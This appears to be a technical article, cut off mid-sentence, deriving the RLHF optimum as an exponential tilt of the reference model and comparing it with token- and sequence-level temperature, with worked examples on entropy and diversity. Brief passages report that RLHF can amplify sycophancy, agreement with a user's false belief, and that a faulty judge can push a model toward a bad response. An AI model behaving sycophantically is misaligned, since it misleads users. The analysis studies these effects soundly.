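# Exponential tilting and temperature scaling: how RLHF reshapes a language model's distribution

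## Response probabilities, temperature, rewards and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers first train a base model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. They usually then fine-tune it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), before using human judgments to make it favor responses that people like. Researchers use "aligned" here to mean little more than that a model has gone through these later stages.

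Aligned models write less varied text than base models. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked an aligned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, and it kept giving the doctor the same name. A much easier way to reduce variety is to lower the sampling temperature, which makes a model's most likely outputs even more likely. Is an aligned model just the base model sampled at a lower temperature?

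The answer matters because changing the temperature for a single choice only sharpens or flattens the existing probabilities, without changing their order. If alignment did no more than that, raising the temperature would restore the lost variety, and the human judgments would have taught the model nothing about which responses to rank first. Fine-tuning in general can do more. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) sampled base models at seven temperatures between 0.5 and 5, and none of these settings matched the fine-tuned versions on both output validity and fit to a target distribution. But that training aimed for well-calibrated probabilities, not human approval, so the result doesn't settle whether RLHF also does more than change the temperature.

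### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats, until it draws a special token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response y, with tokens y_1 to y_N, is therefore a product:

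p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_N | x, y_1, …, y_{N−1})

Every factor is at most 1, so the product shrinks as the response grows. Researchers take its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and state the result in nats. If two log probabilities differ by one nat, the probabilities differ by a factor of e, about 2.7.

The sums get large. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the "branching factor" of several models, roughly the number of tokens that remain live options at a typical step. Its logarithm is the average number of nats per token. On story writing, one base model had a branching factor of 4.05, and the same model after SFT had 2.35, which works out at 1.40 and 0.85 nats per token. A typical 300-token story from the base model then has a log-probability of about −420 nats, or a probability near 10^−182. One from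 the SFT model has about −256. (Yang and colleagues sampled only from the top tokens that cover 90% of the probability at each step, so unrestricted sampling would give somewhat larger figures.)

Small differences per token add up in the same way. If one response's log-probability is higher than another's by 0.1 nats per token, the gap after 300 tokens is 30 nats, which makes the first response about ten trillion times as probable. Longer responses also tend to be less probable than shorter ones, however good either is, which makes it harder to relate probability to quality.

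### Two kinds of temperature

Token-level temperature is the setting that users and programmers normally meet. At each step it raises the probability of every candidate token v to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

p_T(v | x, y_<t) = p(v | x, y_<t)^(1/T) / Z_t

Here y_<t stands for the tokens before step t, and Z_t is the sum over the vocabulary of the probabilities raised to the power 1/T. At T = 1 the distribution is unchanged. Higher values make each token's distribution more uniform, and values near 0 make the choice of token nearly deterministic (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025).

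Sequence-level temperature treats the whole response as the thing to choose. It raises p(y | x) to the power 1/T and divides once, by a sum Z(x) over every possible response:

p(y | x)^(1/T) / Z(x)

Sampling each token at temperature T generally gives a different distribution from raising the whole response's probability to the power 1/T and renormalizing. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the idea that the two are equivalent a "common misconception". A short proof in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the difference comes from the normalization. Multiplying the token-level formula out over a response gives the numerator p(y | x)^(1/T), because the power of a product is the product of the powers. But the denominator is Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_N, and this depends on the tokens in the response. The two distributions agree only if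 that product is the same for every response.

A small example, adapted from Karan and Du, shows the difference. The vocabulary has two tokens, *a* and *b*, and each response is two tokens long. The model starts with *a* 40% of the time, and *b* always follows. It starts with *b* 60% of the time, and then *a* and *b* are equally likely. Setting T = 1/2 squares the probabilities, either at each step or for each whole response.

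| Response | Original | Token-level, T = 1/2 | Sequence-level, T = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 40% | 30.8% | 47.1% |
| ba | 30% | 34.6% | 26.5% |
| bb | 30% | 34.6% | 26.5% |

At the sequence level, the squares are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, each divided by their sum, 0.34. At the token level, squaring the first-step probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 gives token a a probability of 0.16/0.52, or 30.8%. The second step changes nothing, because there is only one option after a and the choice after b is even. Lowering the token-level temperature has turned the most probable response into the least probable one. Sequence-level temperature cannot do this because, as Slocum and colleagues point out, it preserves the order of whole responses.

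*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the general rule that sequence-level sharpening, compared with token-level sharpening, favors tokens whose continuations concentrate on few possibilities. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper that shares its main title with Karan and Du's, proves that the two resulting distributions can be almost disjoint even for two-token responses. In one instance of its construction, the first token is *a* with probability 1/11, and only one continuation can follow it. Otherwise the first token is *b*, followed by one of 10,000 equally likely continuations. At T = 1/2, the first token is *a* about 1% of the time under token-level sampling and about 99% of the time under sequence-level sampling.

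With real models the gap may be much smaller. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, compared per-step and whole-response rescaling for several sampling methods at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. Their accept-or-reject procedure would accept every sample if the two versions were identical, and it accepted over 95%. But their samples came from a model that had gone through RLHF. Such a model has few likely tokens at each step, so the denominators can vary only a little, and the result may not hold for a base model.

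Sequence-level temperature is also hard to use because it requires Z(x), a sum over all possible responses that nobody can compute. Karan and Du avoid computing it by repeatedly rewriting the end of a draft and accepting or rejecting each new version according to a ratio in which Z(x) cancels. *Power-SMC* (2026) instead samples responses token by token and corrects the samples with weights.

Testing whether training amounts to a temperature change requires choosing between token-level and sequence-level temperature. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a single exponent to a game-playing model to see how much of the change from the SFT model to the reinforcement-learned one can be explained by raising probabilities to a power. That exponent applies to each move separately, like a token-level temperature. The RLHF formula applies to whole responses, so it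 should be compared with a sequence-level temperature.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

Human judgments are recorded as preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one a rater chose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its model InstructGPT, describes the procedure that became standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Every two responses in a ranking make a pair, so a ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs.

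Raters disagree, and the usual way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the difference between two scores fixes the probability of a preference:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)]))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater will choose the first is 50%. If the first leads by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it leads by 3, it is 95%. The score difference is the log odds of that choice. Because only differences matter, adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimum of the training that follows, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

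A reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. Developers often build it from the SFT model, replacing the output layer with one that produces a single number. They train it to minimize −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the S-shaped function on the right-hand side of the Bradley–Terry formula. This makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

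The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair of responses were equally hard to judge, each labeler would pick the more popular response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.6. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the rewards of two responses differ by a few units, while their log-probabilities can easily differ by tens of nats.

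### The KL penalty and its coefficient

Reward models are reliable only near the kind of text they learned from, and a model trained to maximize the reward alone can wander off into text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore add a penalty for leaving a reference model, π_ref. This is the model from which the reward training starts, normally the SFT model and not the base model. The trained model π should maximize

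E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the responses that π produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over those same responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Because the average runs over π's own responses, the divergence grows a lot when π writes what the reference model would rarely write, but only a little when π stops writing something. A model that drops half of the reference model's responses (by probability) and keeps the rest in proportion has a divergence of only 0.69 nats. A model that puts all its probability on one 300-token story with a reference log-probability of −256 has a divergence of 256 nats.

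Implementations often apply the KL penalty to each token, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The objective is still defined over whole responses, because the log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the response. The reward is usually given once, for the whole response, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The KL coefficient β sets how heavily divergence is penalized relative to reward. One unit of reward offsets the penalty on 1/β nats of divergence, so a small β lets the reward reshape the distribution more. According to Slocum and colleagues, published work on RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO) usually sets β between 0.01 and 0.1, at which one unit of reward offsets 10 to 100 nats. DPO, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It can do this because the objective's exact optimum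 is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β).

Individual choices vary around that range. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives 0.02 for InstructGPT, and Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default but 0.5 for summarization. Thinking Machines' documentation for its training service, Tinker, describes 0.01 as light and 0.05 as moderate, but the service applies no penalty by default. Some recent experiments go well below 0.01. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tried five values from 0.1 down to 0.002 in an online version of DPO, and 0.002 received the highest rating from the evaluator used as a stand-in for true quality.

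The effect of a given β depends on the reward model and the training algorithm. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), performance fell sharply as β shrank when the reward model had 13 billion parameters, but held up much better when it had 70 billion. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns against comparing β directly between PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, because PPO includes the penalty in the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it as a separate term in the loss.

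### Entropy and the other measures of diversity

Entropy is the measure of spread that fits this mathematics best. For the responses to one prompt it is

H = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

which is the average of minus the log-probability over the model's own responses. Its exponential, exp(H), is the number of equally likely responses that would give the same uncertainty. Yang and colleagues' branching factor is the same quantity per token, exp(H/N). They also show that in a long response the average of minus the log-probability per token settles close to the average entropy of the steps along the way, which is why one figure could serve for both in the story example.

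But entropy measures variety in strings, and a reader may care more about variety in wording or meaning. Researchers often measure lexical diversity, or variety in words and phrases, by counting the distinct n-grams (runs of n words) in a set of samples. Yang and colleagues caution that vocabulary size and output length distort such counts. Semantic diversity is variety in meaning. One measure is semantic entropy, which *Reasoning with Sampling* credits to Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal. To compute it, researchers group the sampled responses that mean the same thing, then take the entropy over the groups. A cruder measure is the share of samples in the largest group of answers. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) reports a median share of 0.38 for a 3-billion-parameter base model and 0.97 for its instruction-tuned version.

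The measures can give different results. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a thousand paraphrases of one answer has 6.9 nats of entropy but no semantic diversity. Restoring a distribution's entropy also does not restore the distribution itself. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that the open model OLMo needed a token-level temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training text. At that setting, less of its output fell within the range of real continuations, and a separate language model assigned the output a lower probability than the training text.

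## When the RLHF optimum is a temperature change

The RLHF objective, average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model, has an exact solution. That solution is the reference model at a different sequence-level temperature only for one family of rewards.

### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt x, and suppose that the trained model π can be any distribution over responses. The objective is

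J(π) = Σ π(y | x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

where the sum runs over all responses y. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to 1 over all responses. It doesn't, so divide it by its sum, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). The result is a proper distribution, the exponential tilt of the reference model:

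π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. Its KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Any other model's objective value is lower by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*).

Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum in this way. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reaches the same formula by setting derivatives to zero, and notes that it holds whether the reward comes from a model of human preferences or an automatic check for a correct answer. The only mathematical condition, given in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), is that Z(x) must be finite, which is always true when the number of possible responses is finite or the rewards have an upper limit.

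The practical conditions are harder to meet, because a neural network may be unable to represent π* and training may stop at a different distribution. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) call the idea that training ends at the tilt a simplifying assumption. Whether real models reach the RLHF target described by the formula is an empirical question.

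### From information theory to DPO

The formula is much older than language models, and physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. In information theory, it gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from a given distribution R, among those under which some function f has a required average. Solomon Kullback and M. A. Khairat published a note on this problem in 1966. By the resulting theorem, any distribution that meets the requirement and has the form R(y) × constant × exp(t f(y)) is the closest one. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, proved the converse, that the closest distribution must have this form, except on outcomes that the requirement rules out.

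The theorem comes with an identity that Csiszar compares to Pythagoras' theorem. If Q is the closest distribution and P is any other that meets the requirement, then

KL(P ‖ R) = KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ R)

To apply this to RLHF, let R be the reference model, f the reward and t = 1/β. Then Q is π*. Of all the models that earn the same average reward as π*, π* has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. Each of the others has a larger divergence from the reference model, by exactly its own divergence from π*.

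Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, π* is then exactly the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. They point out that maximizing the reward alone would instead put all probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward perfectly measured what people want. In their view, the KL penalty explains why RLHF preserves the original model's fluency and diversity. The penalty does prevent collapse onto a single response at any positive β, unless the reference model can produce only one. But how much diversity survives depends on the reward and β, and it can be very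 little, as the special case below shows.

DPO runs the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two of them. This leaves a loss that contains only the trained model and the reference model. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward of a model π. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward can be put in this form by adding a constant for each prompt, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. Adding these constants doesn't change the optimum, and only one choice of them gives this form, the one that makes Z(x) = 1 for every prompt.

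Any change to a model has an implicit reward, even if no one trained the model on a reward. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) computes one for a model changed only by adding text to its prompt. A change of temperature has one too, so whether alignment amounts to a lower temperature depends on the shape of the reward that alignment implies.

### A reward equal to the model's own log-probability

Suppose that the reward is c log π_ref(y | x), where the constant c is the likelihood weight. Then exp(r/β) equals π_ref(y | x)^(c/β), and multiplying by π_ref(y | x) gives

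π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + c/β)

This is the reference model at a sequence-level temperature of

T = β / (β + c)

The power 1 + c/β is the sharpening exponent, γ. The temperature also appears if we put this reward into the objective and collect terms, which gives (β + c) times the average of log π_ref under π, plus β times the entropy of π. If β + c is positive, dividing by it leaves the average log-probability plus T times the entropy, where T = β/(β + c) = 1/γ. One nat of entropy therefore adds as much to this rescaled objective as T nats of average log-probability. When T is low, the optimal policy is less varied and concentrates on responses that are already probable under the reference model.

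Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study this reward with c = 1. Their subject is models that improve without outside feedback, and they use log π_ref as the simplest example of a reward that a model can supply for itself. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* uses the same self-reward, and calls the model's distribution raised to a power the "power distribution". For c = 1, the usual values of β give very low temperatures:

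| β | Sharpening exponent γ | Temperature T | Ratio of two responses one nat apart (2.7 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.091 | about 60,000 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.0099 | about 7 × 10^43 |

In Bayesian terms, the reference model's probability for a response enters once as the prior and 1/β more times as the evidence. At β = 0.01, a response whose reference log-probability is one nat below the top response's has effectively zero probability, even though the KL penalty still applies.

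As β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates its probability on the most likely response. Huang and colleagues prove that finding this response is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. They see training as a way to do this computation in advance, so that the finished model produces high-probability responses by ordinary sampling.

A learned reward could not plausibly have a likelihood weight c anywhere near 1, because rewards vary much less than log-probabilities. If the reward rises by 2 units as the log-probability rises by 30 nats, c is about 0.07. But the temperature depends only on the ratio of c to β, so even this small c gives a temperature of 0.6 at β = 0.1 and 0.13 at β = 0.01.

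The likelihood weight c can also be negative, if the reward is higher for less probable responses. When c is between −β and 0, the exponent lies between 0 and 1, and the optimum is the reference model at a temperature above 1. At c = −β, the average log-probability drops out of the objective and only the entropy remains, so the target is uniform over all possible responses. Nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish, so a language model that reached this target would produce almost nothing else. (Without a limit on length, Z(x) is infinite and no uniform distribution exists.) If c falls below −β, the exponent is negative and the order reverses, so the reference model's least probable response becomes the most probable one.

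### No other reward gives a temperature change

The converse also holds. Suppose that, for some prompt, the tilt gives the same distribution as a temperature T. Then for every response that the reference model can produce,

π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) = π_ref(y | x)^(1/T) / Z_T(x)

where Z_T(x) is the sum that normalizes the right-hand side. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β(1/T − 1) log π_ref(y | x) + β log(Z(x) / Z_T(x))

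The last term doesn't depend on the response, so the reward must be a straight-line function of log π_ref, with slope c = β(1/T − 1). For one temperature to describe the change across all prompts, they must all have the same slope, though the intercept can vary from prompt to prompt.

For some prompts, the requirement of a common slope is the only real restriction. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 to each of two yes-or-no questions, but the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and β = 1. Each question has only two responses, so a straight line fits each question. For the question whose answer is "yes", the optimum raises the probability of "yes" to 0.92, which matches a temperature of 0.58. For the other question, it lowers that probability to 0.60, which matches a temperature of 3.6, so no single temperature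 could produce both changes.

Temperature multiplies all score differences by the same factor, as *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) notes in its analysis of next-token sampling. With three or more responses to a prompt, we can therefore test whether training amounted to a temperature change by dividing each pair's difference in log-probability after training by its difference before. If the ratios differ, it did not. The paper also describes a bonus that fails this test. The bonus favors tokens that would be useful somewhere in a batch of samples, but it shrinks once a token is already likely to appear in the batch, so it does not scale all differences equally.

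Token-level temperature fails the test too. Its implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt, is

β(1/T − 1) log π_ref(y | x) − β(log Z_1 + … + log Z_N)

where Z_t is the normalizing sum at step t. When T is below 1, these sums are at most 1, and they are smallest at steps where the probability is spread over many tokens. Lowering the usual sampling setting is therefore equivalent to rewarding a response for being probable and also for passing through uncertain steps. That extra reward is why *ab* lost its lead in the two-token example.

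### Splitting any reward in two

Few learned rewards will be exactly linear in log π_ref. But one can divide any reward into a linear part and a remainder:

r(x, y) = a(x) + c log π_ref(y | x) + s(x, y)

To choose c, sample responses to the prompt from the reference model, plot their rewards against their log-probabilities and draw the least-squares line. Its slope is

c = Cov(r, log π_ref) / Var(log π_ref)

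and its intercept is a(x). The residual reward s then averages zero over the reference model's responses and has no correlation with log π_ref. In the exponential tilt the intercept cancels, which leaves

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(s(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + c/β

So the optimum for any reward is a temperature change followed by a tilt toward outputs with higher residual reward s. If s is zero everywhere, only the temperature change remains. If c is zero, the temperature stays the same and the whole effect comes from the tilt.

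The algebra works for any value of c, so using the least-squares slope is a convention. That slope leaves the smallest residual reward on typical responses from the reference model. But the optimum may put much of its probability on responses that the reference model rarely writes, and the line can fit badly there. The residual s can also depend on probability even though the two are uncorrelated. If raters like responses of middling probability best, for example, c can be close to zero even though the reward depends only on log π_ref. If all responses to a prompt are equally probable, the slope is undefined and changing the temperature has no effect.

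Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, get the same form by adding a multiple of the reference model's log-probability to the reward. The solution, which they call the "tempered and tilted" distribution, is π_ref^α exp(βr) in their notation. Their α is the exponent γ here, and their β, the weight on the reward, is 1/β here. They also show that adding the log-probability term is equivalent to keeping the original reward and penalizing divergence from a tempered reference model. They choose α, whereas γ here follows from the reward's slope on log π_ref. If their reward already has a slope c on log π_ref, the total exponent is α + c/β, with β in the sense used here.

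Wang and colleagues tested the two parts together in an experiment where they could compute the distribution exactly. A model that reads both images and text answered multiple-choice science questions with a single letter. There were therefore at most five responses, and token-level and sequence-level temperature coincided. Sampling from the model gave 63.4% accuracy. Always choosing its most probable answer, the limit of low temperature, gave 66.1%. They then added an artificial reward whose accuracy they could set, and used 200 questions to find the best exponent and reward weight. With a very accurate reward, the best exponent was close to zero, so the answers depended almost entirely on the reward. With a moderately accurate reward, the best exponent was larger. When the reward was less accurate than random guessing, its best weight was negative, because a low score then indicated a correct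 answer.

In their math experiments they scored each response by its average log-probability per token, to avoid length bias. With this reward, the RLHF optimum is no longer a temperature change. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −10, and another has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −20. The short one is more probable under the reference model by 10 nats. Let β = 0.1, and let the reward be four times the average log-probability per token, which is −4 for the short response and −2 for the long one. Dividing by β and adding the original log-probabilities gives −50 and −40, so the long response now leads by 10 nats, even though the reward is based only on the model's own confidence.

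### What a temperature cannot do

A temperature change preserves the order of responses and keeps equal probabilities equal, but a tilt can reorder responses and separate equally probable ones. If one response is d nats more probable than another under the reference model, the less probable one overtakes it when its reward is higher by more than βd. In terms of the split, its residual reward must be higher by more than (β + c)d, so a positive likelihood weight c makes the reference model's order harder to overturn. If two responses are equally probable, d is zero and any difference in reward separates them.

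Because tilting can reorder responses, it also makes errors in the reward dangerous. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a model that nearly always gives a good output but occasionally gives a bad one, which a faulty judge scores higher. In the simplest version, the model gives one good response with probability 99.9% and one bad response with probability 0.1%. If the judge scores the bad response one unit higher and β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of the bad response by e^10, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to 96%. Lowering the temperature would make the bad response even rarer, and no positive temperature could raise its probability above 50%.

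This example compares both kinds of reward on four responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, using β = 0.5. One reward is log π_ref, which gives γ = 3 and T = 1/3. The other is 0 for the two most probable responses and 1 for the other two.

| Response | Reference model | Optimum for reward log π_ref | Optimum for rewards 0, 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.804 | 0.220 |
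| 2 | 0.3 | 0.174 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.022 | 0.487 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.162 |

With log π_ref as the reward, each probability is cubed and rescaled, so the order stays the same. With the other reward, the third response becomes the most probable, and the entropy rises slightly, from 1.14 to 1.25 nats. Responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so the third is still three times as probable as the fourth. A temperature of 1/3 would have made it 27 times as probable.

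The same example shows why the optimum doesn't put all the probability on one response with the top reward. With rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, the reference model scores 0.20 on the objective and the tilt scores 0.41. A model that always gives the third response gets the full reward of 1, but the penalty for never giving the others lowers its score to 0.05, below the reference model's score.

For this reward, the least-squares slope is −0.57, which is below −β, so the exponent is negative, at about −0.15. On its own, the tempered part would give the four responses probabilities of 0.214, 0.231, 0.255 and 0.300, which are nearly uniform and reverse the reference model's order. The residual rewards are 0.06, −0.24, 0.37 and −0.26, and tilting by them produces the final column of the table. The straight line accounts for 74% of the variance in the reward across the reference model's responses, but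 no exponent could produce the final order, which from most to least likely is the third response, the first, the fourth and the second.

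## What the optimum predicts for diversity

In the four-response example, the entropy fell from 1.14 nats to 0.57 when the reward was log π_ref, but rose to 1.25 when the reward favored the two least probable responses. Both cases used the same reference model and β, so the penalty alone doesn't determine whether the optimum is less diverse than the reference model. The result also depends on how the reward varies with the reference model's probabilities.

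### How entropy changes as β shrinks

Write t for 1/β, so that the tilt is

π_t(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(t r(x, y)) / Z(t)

At t = 0 this is the reference model, and t grows as β shrinks. Taking minus the logarithm and averaging over the tilted model's own responses (an average written E_t) gives the entropy:

H(t) = −E_t[log π_ref] − t E_t[r] + log Z(t)

To differentiate this we need to know how an average changes as t grows. For any quantity g that doesn't itself depend on t,

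dE_t[g]/dt = Cov_t(g, r)

The tilt makes behaviors that correlate with higher reward more common. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply this idea to a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that the average of such a behavior, g, changes from the reference model to the tilted model by exactly Cov(g, exp(r/β))/Z, where the covariance is taken under the reference model. For a weak tilt, this is close to Cov(g, r)/β.

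In the entropy formula, the first term contributes −Cov_t(r, log π_ref). The second contributes −E_t[r] − t Var_t(r), since the covariance of the reward with itself is its variance. The derivative of log Z(t) is E_t[r], which cancels. This leaves

dH/dt = −Cov_t(r, log π_ref) − t Var_t(r)

At t = 0 the variance term vanishes, and the covariance equals c Var(log π_ref) by the definition of the likelihood weight c. So a weak tilt initially lowers entropy if c is positive and raises it if c is negative, however large the residual reward is.

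The variance term dominates as the tilt gets stronger. It lowers entropy whenever rewards differ, even if they are unrelated to the responses' probabilities. This happens even when raters care only about factual accuracy, because the tilt still favors some responses over others. The covariance term can outweigh this loss only if the higher-reward responses are improbable enough under the reference model.

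For a pure temperature change, with r = c log π_ref, the two terms combine into

dH/dt = −c γ Var_t(log π_ref)

If c is positive, this is negative at every β, unless all responses are equally probable. If c is negative, entropy rises until γ reaches zero, where the distribution is uniform, and then falls.

Here are the entropies, in nats, for the two rewards of the four-response example at several values of β:

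| β | Reward log π_ref | Rewards 0, 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

With the second reward, entropy peaks at 1.31 nats when β is about 0.78. At β = 0.5 it is falling, because the covariance term adds 0.29 nats per unit of t while the variance term removes 0.46. Below about β = 0.40 the optimum is less varied than the reference model, and as β approaches 0 its entropy approaches 0.56 nats, the entropy of a 3-to-1 split between the two top-scoring responses. Whether a reward adds or removes diversity can therefore depend on β. If the number of responses is finite and their rewards differ, entropy always eventually falls as β shrinks, though it can settle above the reference model's entropy if many responses tie for the top score.

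Another way to see when a tilt adds entropy is to write

H(π) = −E_π[log π_ref] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Tilting raises entropy only if the model's text becomes less probable under the reference model, by more nats on average than the KL divergence. In the example at β = 0.5, the average of −log π_ref rises by 0.58 nats and the divergence is 0.47 nats, so entropy rises by about 0.10 nats.

Distributions over real responses have far more entropy to lose. Suppose that, over the reference model's responses to a prompt, log-probability has a standard deviation of 15 nats, reward has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.3. The likelihood weight is only 0.02. If log-probability and reward are also jointly normal, tilting leaves their variances and covariance unchanged, and the total loss of entropy is 4.5t + 0.5t². At β = 1, the covariance term accounts for 4.5 of the 5 nats lost. At β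 = 0.1, it accounts for 45 nats and the variance term for 50, out of about 256 for a story from the SFT model discussed earlier. At β = 0.01, the formula gives a loss of 5,450 nats, which is impossible. The normal approximation must fail well before that point, when the tilt has reached the few best responses. These inputs are illustrative, but they show how a weak preference for probable text can remove a lot of entropy at moderate β, and why almost any reward produces a narrow optimum at very small β.

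The likelihood weight measured on the reference model's samples also poorly predicts the effects of strong tilts. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few rare responses with very high rewards reverse the direction of a change as the tilt gets stronger. The direction of entropy's change can reverse for the same reason, since the covariance in its derivative is computed over the tilted model's responses.

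The derivative compares exact optima at different values of β, so it doesn't describe successive steps of a training run. A similar formula for training steps uses the covariance between the log-probabilities of tokens and their advantages, which measure how much better than average each choice turned out. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared that formula with real runs and found generally weak correlations. According to the paper, this is because the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the one developers use.

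### Comparing two responses

Entropy puts the whole distribution into one number. For a pair of responses, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use an exact identity, which follows from the tilt because Z(x) cancels:

log[π*(y_1) / π*(y_2)] = log[π_ref(y_1) / π_ref(y_2)] + [r(y_1) − r(y_2)] / β

If two responses are equally probable under the reference model, the one with higher reward is exp(Δr/β) times as probable as the other at the optimum, where Δr is the difference in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues take a difference of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which gives a factor of e^100, or about 10^43. At β = 0.1, the same difference gives a factor of only 2.7. A slight difference in reward makes the model nearly certain to produce one response rather than the other only when β is small compared with that difference.

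Two responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio at every β, as the last two of the four responses did. Equal rewards are common when an automatic checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest. If the reference model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum, however low β is. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that responses with equal rewards also get the same multiplier under the "forward" KL divergence, which averages the log-ratio over the reference model's responses instead.

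Entropy can fall without any loss of variety among good answers. Suppose a reference model is right 40% of the time, with four equally likely correct answers and 1,000 equally likely wrong ones. Its entropy is 5.37 nats. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.1, the optimum is almost always right and has an entropy of 1.39 nats, but two correct answers drawn at random still differ 75% of the time. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) uses this probability to measure diversity, so that a change in accuracy doesn't obscure a change in variety. The formula predicts that the probability stays constant, but in trained models it often falls.

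When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β decides which matters more. GX-Chen and colleagues work through an example with two groups of good responses. The first has a reward of 0.75 and log-probabilities near −4.05. The second has a reward of 1 and log-probabilities near −5.95. By the earlier rule for when one response overtakes another, the two are equally probable when

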